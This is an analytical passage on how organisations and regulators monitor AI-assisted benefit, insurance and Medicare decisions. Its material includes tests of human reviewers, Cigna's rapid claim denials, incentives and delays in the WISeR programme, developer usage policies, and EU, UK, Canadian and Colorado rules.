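Planting errors in live cases also has ethical limits. If the agency changed 50 correct approvals into denials and caseworkers caught only 20, it would have refused benefits to 30 entitled people. It should instead use copies of closed cases, with the personal details changed, and block them from the payment and letter systems. In prescribing, if that block failed, a dangerous prescription could reach a pharmacy. Where decisions are urgent, time spent reviewing a fictional file can also delay a real patient's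 care, so the deployer may have to run the tests outside the live queue, even though reviewers will then know they are being tested.

The tests deceive reviewers too, if only briefly. The agency can make this less unfair by telling reviewers that tests take place, without saying when. It should also look at workload and training before blaming anyone for a poor result.

### Time, differences and blind first decisions

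The agency can also use its ordinary records to check how long each file was open. If a file was open for three seconds, the caseworker can't have read it. A longer time doesn't prove that the caseworker did read it, since they may have been doing something else while it was open.

If the agency assigns files at random, it can learn from differences in how often caseworkers overturn the agent's denials. Suppose one caseworker overturns four of 200 denials and another overturns 24. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. The second caseworker may be catching more errors or reversing more correct decisions, and the agency can find out which by having an expert decide a sample of both caseworkers' files.

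Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the agent's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance on AI, although people preferred and trusted designs that didn't require it. Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the case from scratch.

The agency could therefore do this for a random 200 denials a month. If caseworkers disagree with the agent on 14% of those files but override it on only 5% of the rest, seeing the agent's answer probably stops them from objecting to about nine denials in every 100. Some of those objections would have been mistaken, so the gap measures the agent's influence rather than the harm it does. Having reviewers decide first doesn't remove that influence, since the pathology experts made their own estimates and still gave in to bad advice.

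### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A 2023 investigation of the US health insurer Cigna by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used the time doctors spent on each case as its central evidence. Cigna's PXDX system checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

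Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, or roughly 3,000 per working day. A former Cigna doctor said of signing off denials in batches, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

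PXDX relied on a fixed list, so it was closer to a rule engine than an AI agent. But if the doctors never opened the files, the software was in effect making the decisions. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a patient who was also a doctor, although the result had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. Few patients would persist that long, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

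Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. When asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company said this description was "incorrect" but declined to give details.

Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, defended it to ProPublica on different grounds, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient. If the list was accurate, a doctor's review might have added little. But Cigna would then have needed to show how often the list was wrong, and a doctor's signature on each letter didn't show that.

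Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system, as described, raised "some red flags". Patients then sued, but I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School told The Hospitalist that they would probably struggle because US Supreme Court decisions have made it harder to get approval for a class action.

In a later investigation republished by the US doctors' group PNHP, former Cigna medical director Debbie Day described a monthly dashboard that compared how many cases each doctor handled. Day and two former colleagues said the dashboard made clear that Cigna valued speed. Cigna replied that its doctors must review each case thoroughly and may not "rubber stamp" denials. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that Cigna also said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. Yet Cigna had shared the dashboard with more than 70 doctors, who could see how their output compared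 with their peers'.

### What reviewers need

A deployer that wants real review has to give reviewers enough time. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. Once the queue exceeds it, the deployer should slow the agent down, pause its less important work or add staff. A single caseworker checking all 100 of the agency's daily denials in a seven-hour day would have about four minutes for each.

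Reviewers also need the right information, and a full log of the agent's work can be too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages while answering a question about US presidents' birthplaces. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

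Reviewers who check only an agent's answer can miss mistakes in its method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. The agent measured only one fly and used its speed as the average. That fly happened to be close to average, so the result passed the laboratory's check, and the researchers found the fault only when they examined the method. A benefits agent could make the same kind of mistake by estimating a year's income from one payslip, which would work for people with steady jobs but give the wrong figure for seasonal workers.

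A short explanation can make reviewers less accurate. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with a machine's help. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. A caseworker reviewing a denial may find the payslip and the income limit more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the applicant doesn't qualify.

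Competence is harder to maintain once the agent does most of the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep their skills through practice, which the AI is now taking over. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people. The agency sends a random 2% of claims to caseworkers to compare their accuracy with the agent's, and this would also help them keep their skills. Training should include examples of the system's failures, because the EDPS reports that this can reduce automation bias.

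Finally, reviewers need the power to overrule the agent without suffering for it. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally change the category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had too much work and too little training to do so properly. The EDPS also reports that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had targets for the number of debt notices, and many sent notices out without proper review.

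Even reviewers with enough power may use it in their employer's interest. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from a discriminatory one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A caseworker whose manager wants fewer payments may therefore be a poor safeguard against wrongful denials, even if they read the files carefully.

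### Can a duty to review do harm?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People accept bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and explanations often fail to help. US judges, for example, frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

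His second objection is that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe. An agency can advertise the algorithm's accuracy and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

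Imperfect review can be better than none, but it can also lead an agency to use an agent it would otherwise have rejected. In the second row of the override table, caseworkers save 100 people from wrongful denials. In the third row, they catch 60 errors but make 40 new ones, so their review removes only 20 errors a month. The agent gets 15% of its denials wrong, and if the agency would never have used it without caseworkers to check it, their presence has led to 240 wrongful denials.

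Some evidence suggests that reviewers can catch mistakes. Green acknowledges a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of his evidence also predates current language models, and the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that better warnings can improve review. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, raises many of the same doubts about human judgement as Green but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard.

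Green doesn't propose removing people either. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to seek public approval. He accepts that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when they need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. The benefits agency could supply part of this evidence by running the agent on closed cases with planted errors before launch, and publishing how many of the errors its caseworkers caught at their normal pace.

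## What did monitoring reveal in Medicare's AI prior-authorization programme?

Medicare's WISeR programme relies on the kind of human check that Green doubts. Private contractors use AI to help assess requests for treatment. Because a clinician must confirm any finding that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules, the programme tests monitoring more than full autonomy.

Traditional Medicare has rarely made doctors ask permission before they treat a patient. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced reviews for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The programme is called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), and CMS assigned one contractor to each state. The services, which CMS considers prone to fraud and waste, include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators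 and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

### From request to appeal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A doctor or supplier sends a request with the patient's records to the contractor, or to the regional company that processes Medicare claims, which forwards it.
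2. The contractor checks that the request falls within the programme and includes the necessary details. If not, it can *dismiss* the request without considering whether the patient needs the treatment.
3. The contractor compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
4. If the request meets the rules, the contractor *affirms* it for 120 days.
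5. If the request seems to fail the rules, a clinician reviews it. If the clinician agrees, the contractor issues a *non-affirmation*, which has to explain the reasons in detail.
6. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and can ask to discuss it with one of the contractor's clinicians.
7. The doctor can also give the treatment anyway and bill Medicare. Medicare then denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal.

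A doctor may skip the prior-authorization request. The claims processor then holds the bill until the contractor has reviewed the patient's records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply.

Appeals are an even weaker signal of mistakes here than in most programmes, because nobody can appeal a non-affirmation itself. A provider first has to deliver the treatment that Medicare has already declined to cover, and risk not being paid. Patients who go without treatment are therefore missing from the appeal figures, even when the contractor was wrong. Resubmissions should reveal more mistakes, because they happen sooner and require only the doctor's time.

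Clinicians don't check dismissed requests, much as patients in Utah could fail at the identity stage without a doctor seeing their request. Some dismissals are harmless, such as those for services that don't need a review, but others leave a patient waiting because a billing number is missing.

### What a refusal earns

CMS pays contractors a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend. For each non-affirmation that stands, the payment is:

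payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The *regional benchmark* is Medicare's average spending in the area on a visit that includes the service, excluding the patient's share. The *discount* removes savings that Medicare was already making. It equals the share of claims for that service that the state's claims processor denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The *quality multiplier* depends on how many of the available quality points the contractor earns.

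With an invented benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%, the contractor would receive:

| Quality points earned | Multiplier | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $900 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $855 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $810 |

The contractor earns nothing for affirming or dismissing a request. It also loses its whole payment for a refusal if the doctor succeeds with a resubmission sent within 120 days, or if anyone wins an appeal. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling payments, and takes them back if appeals succeed later. But if the doctor tries again after the 120 days and succeeds, this counts as a new request under the guide, and the contractor can keep its payment for the first refusal.

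CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules reward getting the first decision right. The contractor receives at most one payment per patient for each service and must cover the cost of every resubmission itself. That cost is probably small compared with the payment. Suppose each review costs the contractor $60. If it refuses a valid request, it spends another $60 when the doctor resubmits successfully, and gains $900 when nobody contests the refusal. On these figures, wrongful refusals are profitable unless doctors get at least about 94% of them reversed. If doctors got only 10% reversed, the contractor would make an average of $804 per wrongful refusal.

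The quality multiplier doesn't change this much. A contractor with 1,000 correct refusals and a top quality score would earn $900,000. If it added 200 wrongful refusals that nobody reversed, and its score fell to the lowest band, it would earn more, $972,000. CMS's powers to withhold payment and remove a contractor from the programme are stronger deterrents, but CMS can use them only after it discovers the errors.

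An incentive to refuse doesn't prove that contractors act on it. Doctors also have an incentive to provide more care, since traditional Medicare pays them for each service. Yaver (2026) opposes the programme but acknowledges this argument for it in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. However, CMS could have paid the contractors differently. It pays its regional claims processors for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

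Under the payment rule, a contractor earns far more from some refusals than from others. KFF puts Medicare's average payment for a nerve stimulator visit at $17,200 in 2024, so with the same 10% discount, refusing one would earn about $3,870. CMS could check whether a contractor's refusal rate rises with the value of the service. If it does, and reviewers elsewhere don't show the same pattern, CMS would have reason to examine those files first.

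### Approval rates without a common denominator

In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had failed at first (22 of every 38), and the remaining 16% of all requests were refused.

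The meaning of the 58% depends on when the physicians reviewed the requests. If they did the compulsory check before a refusal, it is an override rate. The clinicians were then doing much more than approving the software's recommendations, though the software was a poor guide to which requests to refuse. If they reviewed requests only after Cohere had told the doctor of the refusal, the 58% is closer to an overturn rate, and 22 patients in every 100 waited because of a refusal that was later reversed. Some of those refusals may still have been correct on the documents available at the time. In either case, the figures don't show how many of the remaining 16 refusals were right.

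The 84% approval rate is not directly comparable with Medicare Advantage rates, which often exceed 90% according to the Medicare Policy Initiative, because WISeR covers only services that CMS selected as likely to be wasteful. A fair comparison would need Medicare Advantage figures for the same 13 services. The Texas figures also cover only one state and a short period.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 and obtained about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints. It released them in September with Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026). According to EFF, a status report of 30 March shows that two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the programme's first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington State, denied more requests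 than it approved.

The 20,000 denials equal almost a tenth of the number of people who received these services in all six states in 2024. The share of patients who lost treatment could be smaller, because a doctor who resubmits a request twice can receive three denials for one patient. To calculate a rate per patient, CMS would have to link the resubmissions and count each case once.

Virtix's record is harder to justify, although it doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. Doctors may have sent incomplete requests while they learned a new system. But KFF found that use of these services was lower in Washington than in any other WISeR state, at 24 per 1,000 people in traditional Medicare, compared with 43 in Arizona. If heavy use suggests waste, Washington should have had less waste to refuse. This comparison is rough because the states also differ in which of the services their patients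 use.

Three features of the programme can change approval rates even if contractors judge cases the same way. One is whether dismissed requests are counted. If a contractor affirms 500 requests, refuses 300 and dismisses 200, its approval rate is 50% with dismissals included and 62.5% without them.

Exemptions will affect later affirmation rates. CMS lets contractors exempt doctors who have sent at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them affirmed, and contractors may set a lower bar. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* page gives its threshold as 80%. If a contractor receives 4,000 requests from reliable doctors and affirms 90% of them, and receives 6,000 from everyone else and affirms 40%, its overall rate is 60%. Once it exempts the reliable doctors, the rate drops to 40%, even though everyone else's requests are as likely to be affirmed as before. A fair comparison would have to leave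 the exempted doctors out of the earlier figures too.

The third complication is unfinished software. About a month before launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its system wasn't fully tested and that it would automatically approve every request until the system was ready. The company blamed changing requirements and CMS's refusal to delay the start. During any such period, Ohio's approval rate would have been 100% regardless of what patients needed. This could have let wasteful treatments through, and nobody would have appealed those approvals.

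### Delays and warning letters

CMS did notice problems early. Between January and March 2026 it wrote to four of the six contractors, and the letters became public in October, among more than 800 further pages that Cohen and Guariglia (2026) introduce in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Hanson gives their main points:

| Date | Contractor | CMS's concern | Contractor's written reply |
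|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had fixed most causes |
| 20 February | Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal, due on 5 January, had also missed an extended deadline of 5 February | None in the release |
| 27 February | Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters had gone out, and its handling of complaints might be inadequate | The faults were technical and hadn't affected clinical review; it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
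| 17 March | Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions about whether it was following the guidance | None in the release |

Most of these are operational faults. A missing portal or an unsent letter can delay treatment, but it isn't evidence that the contractor misjudged whether anyone needed it. Only the letter to Virtix raises suspicion about the denials themselves, and it doesn't establish an error rate. Hanson points out that the letters don't show whether patients lost necessary care.

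Genzeon's backlog of 459 unanswered requests is also hard to judge without knowing how many requests the company had received. The backlog would be manageable if the total were 5,000, but if it were 1,000, nearly half the patients would have been waiting. The age of the cases is more informative. The oldest had been waiting since around the programme's effective start, which the Medicare Policy Initiative dates to 15 January.

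Zyter's reply illustrates how a contractor can meet a deadline for decisions while doctors are still waiting to hear the result. If its clinicians decided every case within three days but nobody posted the letters, a report on decision times would show no delay. A dispute over CMS's own figures involves the same problem. CMS told members of Congress that contractors were taking between one day and about three. In a letter of 22 June, published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), House Democrats replied that this seemed to measure only the time to the contractor's decision, although doctors also need a tracking number for their claim.

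The claims processor creates that number, which can take 24–36 hours even when everything works, according to the guide. In a March survey about Innovaccer, one medical provider reported waiting more than a month and a half for one. The fault could have been with the contractor, the claims processor or the connection between them, and finding out which would require a timestamp at each stage.

EFF found other long waits in CMS's status reports, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. That case was extreme, but EFF also found that many requests had missed the 72-hour target. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, a critical article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its required turnaround times.

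Hospitals describe much longer delays than the contractors do. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Hospitals had also hired more staff for the paperwork. The survey was small, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, so its figures need checking against the contractors' records. But it measured the whole wait, which the contractors' decision times leave out. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that the contractor Virtix also acknowledged procedural problems.

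Even an approved request can burden the patient. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every few months for a spinal injection. In February, his clinic told him on arrival that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. The two trips took ten hours of driving, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). Oklahoma's contractor, Humata Health, received none of the four warning letters. A case like Curry's would count as a success in its approval rate.

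A few individual cases come closer to showing wrong decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites Seattle Times interviews in which one patient said it had taken more than two months to overturn an incorrect denial. Such cases show that errors can happen and can be slow to correct, but they aren't evidence of how common errors are, because journalists look for patients who have had problems.

### Do the safeguards answer the critics?

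CMS justifies the programme by citing an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasteful. Skin substitutes help explain the concern. KFF found that Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal inspectors had reported unusual billing and several frauds. CMS says that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, and it also points to its audits, the clinician's check, unlimited resubmissions and the right to appeal.

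Skin substitutes are a better argument for acting against waste than for this particular programme. Most of the increase in spending on them came from higher prices, which prior authorisation doesn't control. In January 2026, CMS also cut the price it pays for them nationally, and it expects spending on them to fall by nearly 90% as a result. Skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on WISeR services in 2024, so total spending on those services in the six states would probably have fallen sharply even without AI reviews. To measure WISeR's effect, CMS will have to compare those states with similar ones outside the programme, service by service.

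The clinician's check is the safeguard that matters most to the argument over AI. Senator Patty Murray of Washington told OPB that AI should not decide which care patients receive. Under WISeR's rules, AI can't refuse care on medical grounds without a clinician's agreement. But Cigna's doctors also signed every denial, and the published WISeR figures don't include how long clinicians spend on each file or how often they disagree with the software. If Texas's 58% turns out to be an override rate, it would be good evidence that clinicians there exercise their own judgement, but CMS still couldn't infer from it how clinicians behave at Virtix.

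The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. It also concluded that CMS was legally required to submit the document to Congress before it took effect. GAO did not assess whether the contractors' decisions were accurate.

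GAO's conclusion allowed Democrats to seek a repeal vote that opponents couldn't block with a filibuster. They lost the vote in July, 46 to 50, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Some Republicans also opposed the programme. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on spending federal money on it. *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) treats the committee's vote as another sign of lawmakers' concern. The bill containing the ban stalled, and a temporary spending law kept WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to attach a ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

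WISeR currently covers 13 services, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. An internal plan from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among possible additions. A three-week backlog would be much more dangerous for a cancer patient than for most people waiting for a steroid injection.

### The missing data

The House Democrats' letter asked CMS for figures on each state by 15 July. CMS had not released comprehensive data when they wrote, and the records from EFF's lawsuit have filled only part of the gap. The most useful items on their list would answer specific questions:

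| Missing figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Requests affirmed, refused and dismissed | Refusal rates that people can compare between contractors |
| Refused requests that eventually lead to a paid claim | How many refusals last |
| Appeal and overturn rates | A minimum number of wrongful refusals, if the reversals were right |
| Refusals reversed after a discussion between clinicians | Whether contractors change their minds when a doctor explains the case |
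| Time from request to tracking number | How long doctors really wait |
| Results of CMS's audits | How often contractors apply the coverage rules correctly |

Audits could also detect wrongful affirmations, which the letter doesn't mention, although letting wasteful treatment through would defeat the programme's purpose.

The letter also contains no question about what the software recommended before a clinician saw the request. Without that information, CMS could find that a contractor makes too many errors but not whether the AI or the clinician caused them. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but in September EFF reported that important questions about these systems remained open.

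The central question is what share of the 20,000 refusals were wrong, and CMS could answer it fairly cheaply. A blind audit of 400 refusals chosen at random, mixed with some affirmed requests, would estimate that share to within five percentage points. CMS could also telephone those 400 patients' doctors to find out which doctors had resubmitted the request, which had gone ahead without approval, and which patients had gone without the treatment.

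## Who has to monitor, and who sees the results?

CMS is one of the few organisations that can see both a decision and its consequences. It could audit WISeR's refusals because it can obtain the contractors' files and ask doctors what happened to their patients.

Suppose a model update causes the benefits agency's agent to misread one type of pension statement. The model's developer knows about the update but doesn't see the appeals. The agency sees a few more appeals than usual but may not know about the update. A regulator hears of the problem only if the agency reports it or people complain. A pensioner can tell that the agent got her income wrong, but not that it made the same mistake with 40 other people.

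The agency is best placed to assemble this evidence, because it holds the files and can ask the developer about the model. It also has the most to lose if the result is bad, so the rules on what it must record and whom it must tell are important.

### What developers require

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models for consequential decisions. In areas such as credit, insurance, access to health care and public benefits, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It does not exempt dealings between businesses, unlike Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update*, which applied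 the requirements only to outputs that consumers see.

Where the law permits, the policy lets an agent pay an insurance claim, approve treatment that a clinician has ordered, or grant a public benefit without human review. The decision has to be wholly favourable, so a reduced payment still needs a reviewer. These exceptions don't cover loans or prescriptions. If the benefits agency's agent ran on an Anthropic model, it could approve claims in full by itself, but a person would have to review each of its 2,000 monthly denials.

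OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include credit, insurance, medicine and essential government services. The 2025 version had "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording also covers transactions and submissions, so a deployer can't avoid the rule by arguing that its agent only carried out a payment. OpenAI lists no general exception for favourable decisions, but it can grant exceptions to particular partners.

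Neither policy requires deployers to report how many people they refuse, how many appeal or how often the agent is wrong. The developers can suspend customers who break the rules, but they have trouble detecting some violations. For example, a developer can't see whether a caseworker approves denials in batches without opening the files, because this happens in the agency's own software.

### What a developer can measure

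Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a developer can learn about the agents its customers run. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 *tool calls* (a model's requests to use other software, for example to look up a record or send an e-mail) from customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models. They used Claude, Anthropic's model, to estimate from each call and its context how risky the call was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved.

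| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A person apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| Apparently irreversible action | 0.8% |
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |

These figures are broadly reassuring about agents in general but provide little information about decision agents. Finance, customer service and other fields each made up no more than a few per cent of the calls. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long tasks. If a coding task takes 200 calls and a benefits claim takes five, one coding task counts as much as 40 claims. The published groups of similar tasks leave out tasks that too few customers perform, which could exclude an unusual decision agent.

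The 73% is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But a person might also review an agent's work later, outside Anthropic's view. The 0.8% depends on what counts as irreversible. A denied claim is easy to change in a database, but the applicant may already have missed a rent payment.

Anthropic can't reliably connect separate calls from the same customer's agent. It might see one call that reads a payslip and another that sends a letter without knowing that both belong to the same claim. It also can't always tell real actions from tests.

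Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding product. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions also covered only Claude Code.

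The researchers concluded that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. That makes sense for programming, where people can test the code and stop the agent halfway through, and the researchers acknowledge that software is unusually easy to check. Their conclusion is less convincing for benefits decisions, because nobody can stop a denial letter after it arrives. Anthropic's own policy now requires review before most high-stakes decisions.

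### What supervisors know about banks and insurers

Financial supervisors can demand information that a model's developer never sees, but they don't always ask for it. For example, the NAIC has surveyed insurers about what they use AI for, but an insurer could answer fully without knowing how many of its denials were wrong.

Examinations can reveal more than surveys. FINRA examined brokers' controls and found unreasonable thresholds. A broker asked only whether it had limits could truthfully have answered yes. Supervisors of lenders and insurers could likewise ask for a list of blocked decisions, the latest audit sample and the files on a few reversed decisions.

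### The record of each decision

All of this depends on a record that lets someone reconstruct the decision later. Suppose the benefits agency's agent refuses a claim because the applicant earns too much, and she wins her appeal. A useful record might contain:

| What to keep | In this case |
|---|---|
| Inputs, exactly as the agent received them | Application form and a photograph of a payslip |
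| Versions of the model, prompt and rules | New model version, two days old |
| Tool calls and their results | Income database returned last year's earnings |
| Decision, stated reason and confidence | Denied, income above the limit, 92% confident |
| Authority checks | Denial referred to a caseworker |
| Reviewer, what they saw and what they did | Caseworker saw the agent's summary but not the payslip, and agreed |
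| Later events | Appeal succeeded without new evidence |

The record shows that the agent applied the income limit correctly to the wrong year's income. The agency can now search for other claims in which the database returned old figures. It can also see that the caseworker had little chance of catching the mistake. If the agency had kept only the denial and the stated reason, it might have blamed the new model, which may not have caused the mistake.

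A model's stated reason isn't always what produced its decision. The agency can test this by rerunning the claim with the correct income. If the agent still denies the claim, something else contributed to the denial.

The record also has to show who was responsible. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, warns that many companies point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the case goes next.

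Chauvin and colleagues found apparent changes to models that vendors hadn't explained, so the agency should store the results of its regular test runs alongside the version number in case the number is inaccurate. It could also give each claim a random case number and attach it to every call the agent makes for that claim. The developer could then connect those calls without learning the applicant's name.

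### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require most of this monitoring for "high-risk" systems. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, and setting prices for life and health insurance. The list doesn't include ordinary decisions on insurance claims, so an agent that rejects a claim for a damaged car may fall outside these rules.

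According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an official summary of deployers' duties, the deployer must follow the system's instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor how the system works and tell people that AI is involved in decisions about them. According to the text reproduced by Bluenote Logic, a deployer that finds a serious incident must immediately inform the provider (the company that supplied the system), and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

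Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is short for many consequential decisions. If an agency refuses a claim in January and the applicant wins an appeal in September, the log may already be gone. Deployers should keep the logs at least until the last appeal or outcome they expect.

The provider must also follow a *post-market monitoring* plan for collecting information on how its system performs in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, which may leave providers only three months before the high-risk duties begin. The template could name specific measures, such as overturn rates and audit sample results. Otherwise, providers of similar agents might collect figures that can't be compared. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which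 providers prepare for authorities and assessors, not for the public.

The July amendments also include a long transition for existing systems. A private lender whose agent is in use before December 2027 is covered only if the agent's design later changes significantly. Coverage could therefore depend on whether a new model version counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

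One amendment lets deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data won't work. They have to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment doesn't require these checks, so a deployer can still avoid finding out whether its system is biased.

### Rights over automated decisions in the EU, UK and Canada

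The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make automated decisions about contracts easier.

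A deployer can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But Article 22 protects people one at a time, so a lender could properly answer every request for human review without ever calculating its error rate.

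The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the equivalent British rule. Organisations can now make more kinds of significant decision automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive information such as health data. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest it. The rate of successful challenges is therefore a more important warning sign, but the Act doesn't require organisations to publish it.

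Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more to be published, but it covers only federal departments. They must assess a system's likely impact before using it, publish the assessment, monitor outcomes and offer people a way to challenge decisions. They must also publish information on how effective and efficient the system is. A department could meet that last requirement with figures on speed and cost, so people outside it may still not see an error rate.

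### Colorado's new law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in consequential decisions, but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

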